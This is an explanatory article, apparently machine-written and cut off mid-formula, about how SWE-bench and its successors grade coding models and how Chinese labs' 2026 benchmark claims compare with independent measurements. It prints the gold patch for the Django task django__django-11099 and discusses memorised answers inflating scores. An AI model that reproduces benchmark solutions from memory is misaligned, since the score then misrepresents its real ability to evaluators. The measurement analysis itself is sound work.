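# Chinese AI labs on the coding leaderboards, and what SWE-bench and similar tests show about real software-engineering ability

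## How does SWE-bench turn a bug report into a score?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI models that write software. In each task, a model receives the code of a real program and a written report of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. Automatic tests check the result, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which all the tests pass. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published the benchmark in October 2023, and most attention has since moved to two successors, SWE-bench Verified (2024) and SWE-bench Pro (2025). AI companies in the United States and China quote these scores when they release a model, so the scores are commonly used to compare the two countries' labs at programming.

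A *repository* is a project's code together with the history of its changes. An *issue* is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. To resolve an issue, a developer edits the code and submits the edits (the *patch*) as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. SWE-bench takes issues that have already been resolved this way, restores the code to its state before the fix, and gives the issue to a model.

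### One task from start to finish

Django is a free toolkit, written in Python, for building websites. Part of it checks the usernames that people pick when they sign up. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported on Django's bug tracker that this check had a hole. Two validators, one for plain ASCII letters and one for all alphabets, compared each name with the same pattern:

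```
^[\w.@+-]+$
```

The `^` marks the start of the name and the `$` marks its end. The square brackets list the permitted characters (`\w` covers letters, digits and the underscore), and the plus sign after them means "one or more of these". The bug comes from the `$`, which in Python matches at the end of the text but also just before a final newline, the invisible character that ends a line. Django would therefore accept "alice" followed by a newline as a valid username. Grosse attributed this to "a little known quirk of Python regexes" (a regex is a pattern of this sort) and suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the very start and end.

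That text is the entire instruction for the task labelled django__django-11099. It comes with a complete copy of Django as it stood just before the fix. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that these copies average about 407,000 lines of code across the Django tasks. Finding the right place in the code is often a good part of the work, but here it is easy because Grosse named the module.

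The human-written fix that Django's maintainers merged serves as the reference solution, or *gold patch*. It makes the same one-line edit twice, once in each validator. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints it in full, as an example of an answer that a model could recite from memory:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
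```

The fix differs slightly from Grosse's proposal. The contributor who wrote it found that `^` and `\A` behave the same way in these validators and left the start of the pattern alone. Django still has the pattern in this form. The benchmark's public dataset stores the gold patch alongside the issue, and SWE-bench's documentation labels that field "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

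The project's own tests grade the model's attempt, and no person reads it. Two copies of Django's test file, archived by the Linux distribution Debian, show how this works. In the copy from version 1.11, Debian's *test_validators.py*, two tests check that the username validators accept "joe" and "René" and reject "o'connell". In the copy from version 6.0, Debian's *test_validators.py*, both tests' lists of bad names have an extra entry that ends in a newline. The two newer tests fail on the unrepaired code, because the validators accept the extra name, and pass after the fix. The benchmark's term for such tests is *fail-to-pass*.

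The same file holds many tests of other behavior, such as whether Django rejects a password that is too short or too common. A fix to usernames should not change those results. Tests that pass both before and after the human fix are called *pass-to-pass* tests, and they are meant to catch a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another. The model sees neither kind of test while it works, so they are usually called *hidden tests*.

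Jimenez and colleagues grade a patch as follows:

1. Reset the repository to its state before the fix and install the software.
2. Add the new and changed tests from the original pull request.
3. Apply the model's patch. If it does not fit, a script tries to repair its formatting. If that fails too, the task scores zero.
4. Run the tests and read off which ones passed.
5. Count the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passed. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

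Grosse's version of the pattern would score the same as the merged one, because these tests check how the validators behave, not how they are written. A patch that fixed only one of the two validators would score zero. So would a patch that rejected every username, because the validators must accept "joe".

The leaderboards show the *resolve rate*, which is the share of tasks that a model resolves in this sense. In a set of 500 tasks, each task counts for 0.2 percentage points, however many lines the human fix took.

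### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that popular projects have better documentation and tests. They chose 12 repositories and collected 93,139 pull requests from them. A first filter kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.

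For the second filter, the researchers installed each candidate's software and ran the tests twice, once without the human fix and once with it. They threw out every candidate that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function by a name that only the fix introduces, because a programmer who had read only the issue could not guess the name. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests.

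| Repository | What it is | Pull requests collected | After first filter | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Web framework | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | Computer algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | Documentation generator | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | Plotting | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | Testing framework | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
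| xarray | Labelled data arrays | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Pylint | Code checker | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| Requests | Web requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| Flask | Small web framework | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |

Django alone supplies 37% of the tasks. On average, an issue is 195 words long and its gold patch edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. A few very large changes raise those averages, and the largest gold patch runs to 5,888 lines. The median task is much smaller, with around 15 changed lines in a single function, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

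The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

When the benchmark came out it looked close to impossible. The best model in the paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

### How SWE-bench Verified came down to 500 tasks

The collection pipeline needed little human labour, and it had no step in which a person compared each issue with its tests. By August 2024 the top system on the leaderboard resolved 20% of the tasks, and OpenAI staff suspected that many of the rest were hard or impossible for anyone to solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how they checked this with SWE-bench's creators.

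OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They graded whether the issue gave enough information to work from and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, using a scale from 0 to 3 on which higher grades meant worse problems. A task was removed if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. One of those tests requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions. Including tasks with other defects, the review removed 68.3% of the sample.

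This rule is strict, and OpenAI acknowledged that it probably removed good tasks along with bad ones. By calculation, about 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a person more than an hour, then chose randomly from the rest to reach 500.

Scores rose immediately, with OpenAI's GPT-4o going from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% of the original tasks within an hour, and in Verified that share is above 90%. But OpenAI also compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen within the difficulty bands too, most clearly in the two easiest. Removing impossible tasks would raise scores within a band, which a shift towards easy tasks alone would not do.

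The Verified score then became the standard figure in model announcements. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its own results on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and memorised answers.

### What the 500 tasks ask for, and what they leave out

Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025) examined the set in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and tests models. The reviewers had estimated that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer who knows the code under 15 minutes, and that 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. They put only three tasks above four hours. Longer tasks also needed more changes to the code, with an average of 5 changed lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next, and 50 for tasks of one to four hours. The Django username fix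 changed two lines, which is below average even for the quickest group.

The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four of these were labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks is a small sample, though, and the engineers may not have known the code, which would have slowed them down.

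Verified also covers a narrow range of software and tasks. Django makes up nearly half of it, a larger share than in the original, and five repositories account for over 80%. Bug fixes are 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) 4%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of them concern Python code that is public on the internet, whereas most software engineers work on private code that is not in a model's training data.

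Some of this narrowness comes from how the tasks were selected. A merged pull request that includes its own tests is probably a contained fix. The review for Verified then removed unclear issues, but unclear requests are a large part of an engineer's work. Someone has to find out what the customer meant, or decide whether a feature is worth having, before anyone writes code.

Even in the Django case, SWE-bench leaves out much of the human work. Someone had to accept Grosse's report as a real bug. A reviewer then pointed out that the new tests did not cover a newline at the *start* of a name, so the contributor went back to check how `^` behaves. Of this work, SWE-bench keeps only the edit and the final tests. A model does not have to write tests that others will rely on or answer a reviewer.

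The hidden tests also don't measure style or design. Jimenez and colleagues looked closely at 11 patches by early models and found that they were written to solve only the exact problem, with little regard for the conventions of the surrounding code. The human fixes often improved the structure of the code around the bug and prevented future bugs.

Researchers disagree about how much help the issue should contain. Grosse's ticket includes a working fix, and suggested fixes are not rare in the benchmark. Some researchers call this a leak of the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. That seems a sound defence of the benchmark's realism, but the model on this task still has less to work out than the word "resolved" might suggest. Brand and Denain draw a modest conclusion from a near-perfect score, which they take as strong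 evidence that a model can repair small to medium issues in Python repositories without help.

### The harness, the number of attempts, and who ran the test

A language model by itself only produces text. To open files, edit them and run programs, it needs a *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks code for errors, and a search tool.

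The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain report smaller but still large gaps on Verified, such as 62.3% against 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. SWE-bench therefore keeps a full leaderboard for complete systems of any design and a separate comparison, "Bash Only", for the language models themselves.

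A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. In *single-attempt* scoring, or pass@1, the model tries each task once and submits one patch. In *multiple-attempt* scoring, the harness may let the model write several patches and then choose one to submit without knowledge of the hidden tests, or the evaluator may count the task as resolved if any one of *k* attempts passes, which is called pass@*k*. Pass@*k* is much more lenient. If a model solves a certain task half the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Single-attempt scores are closer to what a programmer gets from a coding assistant, and Brand and Denain recommend watching those.

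It also matters who measured a score. A *self-reported* score is one that the model's own developer measured and published. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported 57.6% on Verified for its R1-0528 model, but Epoch AI got 33% when it ran the same model with its own tools. DeepSeek had used a different harness, Agentless, and Brand and Denain observe that developers tune their models to some harnesses more than others. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often could not operate the tools at all, and each such failure counted as an unresolved task. The gap of nearly 25 points therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, but it does show that the difference between one lab's self-reported score and an outsider's score for another lab can't be read as a difference in skill. This caution applies to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to DeepSeek.

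R1-0528 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Outsiders can test such a model on their own machines, while they can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight.

Two evaluations under the same benchmark name may cover different tasks. Epoch AI's current results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives scores on 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones Epoch AI could validate on its own infrastructure. The page also notes a major upgrade to the harness in February 2026, so its older and newer scores may not be comparable.

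### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Pro*, set out to build a harder test that models were less likely to have met in training. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 repositories, which anyone can download;
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other repositories, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public set;
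- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, which Scale AI bought from start-ups. It publishes the scores on this set but not the code.

The code in the first two sets is public, but its "copyleft" licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who builds on it to share the result on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But the licences only deter copying and can't prevent it, so the start-ups' code is better protected.

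The tasks are much larger than Verified's. Deng and colleagues left out every fix under ten lines, and the average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so no single project can dominate as Django does in Verified. The tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, but few or none use Java, C++ or Rust.

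Larger changes bring back the problem of the unguessable name, because a new feature can have many correct designs and the project's tests fit one of them. Deng and colleagues dealt with this by adding detail to each task. Each task has a problem statement, which people rewrote from the original discussion (in one case from a one-line commit message with no description). It also has a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of the functions to create. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. Its requirements cover what to do if a search returns more than one book, and its interface section gives the name of the function, `fetch_google_book`, along with the file it belongs in and what it should return.

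In one series of runs, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public set with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid but different designs. Whatever the causes, a Pro score measures how well a model builds something to a detailed specification and is little evidence of whether the model could have written that specification.

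Spending limits also affect how models compare. In the paper's main results, where each model had up to 50 turns per task, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public set and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7%. In the runs that also capped the cost at $2, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% and Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6%, which on its own would suggest that GPT-5 is clearly the better engineer.

The same main results include two open-weight models, which Scale AI ran on its own hardware with the same harness and instructions as the rest. Kimi K2 Instruct, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resolved 27.7% of the tasks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resolved 16.2%. The best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 43.6%. These are all 2025 models, so the results don't show how current models rank, but a fair comparison needs this kind of set-up, with one evaluator, one harness and one attempt per task.

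Every model did worse on the start-ups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score there, at 17.8%, while GPT-5 scored 15.7%, down from 41.8% on the public set. Either unfamiliar or harder code would produce such a drop, and the scores alone don't show which caused it because the two sets share no tasks.

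## Have Chinese labs led the coding benchmarks, and who measured it?

Chinese models narrowly took first place on at least three coding benchmarks in 2026. The clearest case was on SWE-bench Pro in April, when a Chinese model led every publicly available rival for nine days, by 0.7 points. In most cases, the lab that built the model also ran the test. The SWE-bench team's comparison from February is better evidence because every model got the same prompt. In that comparison, a Chinese model finished one point behind the leader.

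Five Chinese companies built most of the models that compete for these places:

- Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI describes it as the first open-weight model of that size.
- Z.ai, a Beijing company whose Chinese name is Zhipu AI, develops the GLM models.
- MiniMax sells its M series largely on low cost.
- DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model alarmed the US tech industry in early 2025, now develops the V4 series.
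- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models.

The table gives the Chinese labs' main coding results of the year. Each date is the model's release date, except for the SWE-bench team's run. The result for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is from a test run some time after the model's release by Surge AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

| Date (2026) | Model | Benchmark | Score | Nearest rivals | Who ran the test |
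|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 13 | MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.2% | Claude Opus 4.5 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 80.8% | MiniMax; Anthropic for the Claude models |
| February 19 | MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified, same prompt for all | 75.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 76.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 75.8% | SWE-bench team |
| April 7 | GLM-5.1 | SWE-bench Pro | 58.4% | GPT-5.4 57.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 57.3% | Z.ai |
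| Late April | Kimi K2.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 58.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 64.3%, GPT-5.4 57.7% | Moonshot AI; rivals' developers |
| June 13 | GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Pro | 62.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 69.2%, GPT-5.5 58.6% | Z.ai |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | ProgramBench | 77.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol 77.6%, Claude Fable 5 76.8% | Moonshot AI; Vals AI for the rivals |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | SWE-Marathon | 42.0% | Claude Opus 4.8 40.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.0% | Moonshot AI |
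| August | Qwen3.8-Max | sudo L7 | 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 45.6% | Surge AI |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%, GPT-6 Astra 58.2% | Moonshot AI |

### February: MiniMax M2.5 and a comparison with one prompt

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that the licence of MiniMax M2.5 gives the model's release date as February 13. In its launch post, MiniMax called the model "SOTA in coding" (state of the art, or the best so far) and listed its SWE-bench Verified score of 80.2% first among the evidence. Anthropic had already reported higher scores on that benchmark, 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

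MiniMax reported two wins over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, each in a different harness. M2.5 scored 79.7% against 78.9% in Droid, and 76.1% against 75.9% in OpenCode, where the margin is a single task out of 500. MiniMax's headline figure came from a third harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, with the default system prompt replaced, and was averaged over four runs. M2.5's score varied by about four points across the three harnesses, which is several times any lead MiniMax reported. MiniMax made a stronger claim about price, reporting that M2.5 took about as long per task as Opus 4.6 (22.8 minutes against 22.9) at a tenth of the cost.

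Within a week, the SWE-bench team published its own new results. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed them because the labs had not reported these scores themselves. The team ran its "Bash Only" comparison on the 500 Verified tasks, using the same simple harness and system prompt for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. M2.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash tied for second with 75.8%, just ahead of Opus 4.6 with 75.6%. Three more Chinese models made the top ten: GLM-5 (72.8%, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2), Kimi K2.5 (71.4%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (70.8%).

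Four of these models also have a score from their own developer, so it is possible to see how much each one lost when somebody else ran the test:

| Model | Developer's own score | SWE-bench team's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 4.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 5.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 71.4% | 5.4 points |

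The two Chinese models' scores fell about as much as those of the two American models. Some drop was to be expected, since the harness was plain and no lab had tuned it for its own model. If MiniMax or Moonshot AI had inflated their scores much more than Anthropic did, their models should have fallen further. Four models is a small sample, but this is some evidence against the suspicion that Chinese labs' self-reported scores are less reliable than Western ones.

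Willison pointed out that the run omitted OpenAI's best coding model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, perhaps because OpenAI did not yet offer it to outside developers. Nine of the top ten were labelled "high reasoning", a setting that lets the model think at length before it answers. Opus 4.6 was not, which may be why its predecessor beat it. Because the models shared a prompt, the scores also exclude any gain from a lab's better harness, although customers who use that harness benefit from it.

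### April: nine days in first place

GLM-5.1 has the best claim to an outright Chinese lead on a SWE-bench test. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* dates the model's release to April 7. Z.ai's *GLM-5.1* (2026) reported 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro and called this "a new state-of-the-art result". In Z.ai's comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.3%. The lead over GPT-5.4 is about five of the 731 public tasks. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* noted at the launch that nobody outside the company had evaluated the model.

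Z.ai's figure for Opus 4.6 is nearly four points higher than the usual one. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026) gives 53.4%, as does Moonshot AI. The higher figure made Z.ai's lead over Opus 4.6 look smaller, so it seems unlikely to be a trick. First place is the same with either figure, since GPT-5.4 was the closest rival in both cases.

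On the day GLM-5.1 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, mainly to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had "the highest scores of any model yet developed" on several coding tests. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, 19 points above GLM-5.1, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use, and reported a score of 64.3%. GLM-5.1 therefore led for nine days among models open to the public, but it never led if Mythos Preview is counted.

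Even at launch, GLM-5.1 did not lead in every kind of programming. In Z.ai's own results on NL2Repo, which tests a model's ability to generate a whole repository, GLM-5.1 scored 42.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 49.8%. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.1 ranked just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into one score, which covers general knowledge and office work as well as code.

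Later in the month, Kimi K2.6 narrowly outscored GLM-5.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reported 58.6%, averaged over ten runs in an in-house harness adapted from SWE-agent. In Moonshot AI's benchmark table, K2.6 has the best score on this test, ahead of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, but the table leaves out Opus 4.7, which had scored almost six points more. Moonshot AI knew of Opus 4.7, because a footnote cites that model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) as the source for some of the other scores.

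Outside testing at the end of April showed a wider gap. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), K2.6 scored 54 on the index, level with a model from the phone maker Xiaomi, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60.

### June: GLM-5.2 passes GPT-5.5 but not Claude

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13. Shen and Chang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, called it the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. M2.5 had shared second place in the SWE-bench team's run four months earlier, so the claim depends on whether SWE-bench counts as major.

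Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8* (2026), lists GLM-5.2 at 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro. Two other Chinese models in the same table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (60.6%) and MiniMax M3 (59.0%), also beat GPT-5.5 (58.6%), while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 55.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well above all of them, at 69.2%.

LLM Stats ranked GLM-5.2 fifth overall in June, behind four Claude models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 80.0%. But Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 the day before GLM-5.2's launch to comply with a US government directive, and had never offered Mythos Preview to the general public. Without those two, GLM-5.2 was third. LLM Stats lists all 32 of its SWE-bench Pro results as self-reported and none as independently verified, so the American labs' rankings rest on the same kind of evidence as the Chinese labs' rankings.

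Z.ai's model card is unusually clear about who ran what. Z.ai tested SWE-bench Pro itself, using the OpenHands harness and a prompt tailored to the task. Outside organisations ran three of the other coding tests:

| Benchmark | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
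| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

All three rank the models in the same order as Z.ai's own SWE-bench Pro comparison, with GLM-5.2 behind Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5. This makes the SWE-bench Pro result easier to believe, but it doesn't settle whether GLM-5.2 is better than GPT-5.5. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Z.ai measured 46.2% for GLM-5.2 and listed GPT-5.5 at 70%.

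Two rows of the card show that the choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to finish at a computer's command line. On version 2.1, with a harness called Terminus-2, Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 85% to 81%. In the next row, labeled "Best Reported Harness", GLM-5.2 won by 82.7% to 78.9%. The 78.9% cannot be the best score for Opus 4.8, since the row above lists 85%.

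### July and August: Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that the model's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first on two of the eight coding benchmarks in the launch table, ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon. Either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol led the other six. Those six included Moonshot AI's own internal test, Kimi Code Bench 2.0, on which the company reported 76.9% for Fable 5 and 72.9% for K3.

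Neither of K3's first places is secure. On ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks, it leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 points, or less than one task. Moonshot AI also ran K3 in its own harness, KimiCode, and took the two leading rivals' scores from the testing company Vals AI.

K3's two-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon is weak evidence that it is the better model, although the comparison seems fairer because Moonshot AI ran K3 and both Claude models in Claude Code. K3 got 42%, Opus 4.8 got 40% and Fable 5 got 35%, but a month earlier Abundant AI had measured Opus 4.8 at 26% on a benchmark with the same name. A different version of the test might explain part of this gap. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* lists GLM-5.2 at 19.4% on SWE-Marathon 1.1, while Z.ai's card has 13%, the figure Moonshot AI used.

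On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5% in Moonshot AI's own harness, KimiCode, and 67.3% on the benchmark's official leaderboard with the simpler mini-SWE-agent harness. KimiCode therefore seems to have given K3 almost no advantage on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 73%.

Rivals' scores can also change after a launch. In July's table, K3 led Fable 5 by 88.3% to 84.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot AI later raised Fable 5's score to 88.0% in its *Kimi K3* model card, which erased most of that lead.

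Independent testing roughly confirmed Moonshot AI's own account of K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the model at 57 on its index, in third place behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Opus 4.8 at 56 and noted that the top three models came from three labs and were within three points of each other. Third is the highest place these accounts record for any Chinese model on the index up to then, but the index covers more than programming, so the ranking doesn't show that K3 led in coding.

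Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models followed in August, and the small one attracted the most attention. Willison's posts tagged "artificial-analysis" (2026) report an index score of 52 for Qwen3.8 27B, one point behind both GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many parameters, respectively. The large version, Qwen3.8-Max, looks much weaker on Surge AI's test, as does Kimi K3.1 Pro.

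### October: a close second on one test, far behind on another

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. It is K3 with more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, and much of that addition was practice on tasks with automatic feedback. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer and harder version of the command-line test. Claude Opus 5.5 had 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra had 58.2%. Moonshot AI accurately described its model as "narrowly behind" Opus 5.5.

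Surge AI's sudo L7 benchmark, named for a senior grade of engineer at large technology companies, ranked the models very differently. Its 60 tasks test whether a model can navigate an unfamiliar system, choose a design, notice hidden risks, and recognise when working code should not be released to customers. K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max each scored 16.7%. GPT-6 Astra, which K3.1 Pro had beaten by more than seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, scored 31.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%.

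This could mean that Chinese models are better at tasks with a clear target than at engineering judgement. It could also reflect the choices of one company that sells evaluations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below both Chinese models, so the results don't divide neatly by country.

By this time the labs had begun moving away from the SWE-bench tests. The coding section of Moonshot AI's K3 table includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. Z.ai published scores for its newer GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, but SemiAnalysis found no SWE-bench Pro score for it, so GLM-5.3 can't be compared with GLM-5.1 on the benchmark GLM-5.1 once led.

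### The same model in October and in December

Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index on launch day, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison judged that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before, though Moonshot AI did not plan to release the weights until early November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the same score but ranks the model fourth of 215, perhaps because it counts different settings of one model separately.

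Newer American models soon pushed K3.1 Pro down the rankings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind those two, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As a coding agent, Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was already ahead of K3.1 Pro in October, so unless Artificial Analysis has since revised their scores, K3.1 Pro could be no higher than fifth by early December. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

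Index scores from different seasons can't be compared directly. K3 scored 57 in July, while K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI says improved in every domain, scored 55 in October. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in October. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53, lower than Fable 5 had, but Claude Opus rose from 56 for version 4.8 to 58 for version 5.5. The other scores probably fell because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. Its October version combined ten tests, of which only Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, are mainly about code.

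Two models can swap places even when neither has changed. In June, Opus 4.8 was 0.7 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on FrontierSWE. By July 16, Moonshot AI had recalculated the results from the benchmark's raw scores, and GLM-5.2 was ahead by 0.6 points. Every model that appears in both tables has a lower FrontierSWE "dominance" score in July, which suggests that the score depends partly on which other models are compared.

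Western models lose their places just as quickly. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model ranked third of 176 on Epoch AI's index of combined benchmarks at its release in April, and later 30th of 240. Epoch AI also measured it at 83% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic had reported 87.6%, a difference similar to those in the SWE-bench team's February run. Opus 4.7 had displaced GLM-5.1 on SWE-bench Pro. According to Doubleword's *GLM-5.1*, the hosting company retired that model on October 30 and told customers to switch to GLM-5.3.

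## When is a lead of one or two points a real difference?

GLM-5.1 led SWE-bench Pro in April by 0.7 points, or five tasks out of 731. Two equally good models would usually differ by at least that much by chance. A lead of one or two points can still be real, but only if the models succeed and fail on nearly the same tasks and the evaluator ran both under the same conditions. The scores in the tables that labs publish at a launch often come from different conditions, because each developer chose its own harness and limits.

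### The luck in a single score

A benchmark is a sample. The 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro stand in for all the similar tasks that its makers could have collected, and a model would score a little differently on another 731. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically moves for this reason. For a resolve rate p on n tasks, the formula is:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
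```

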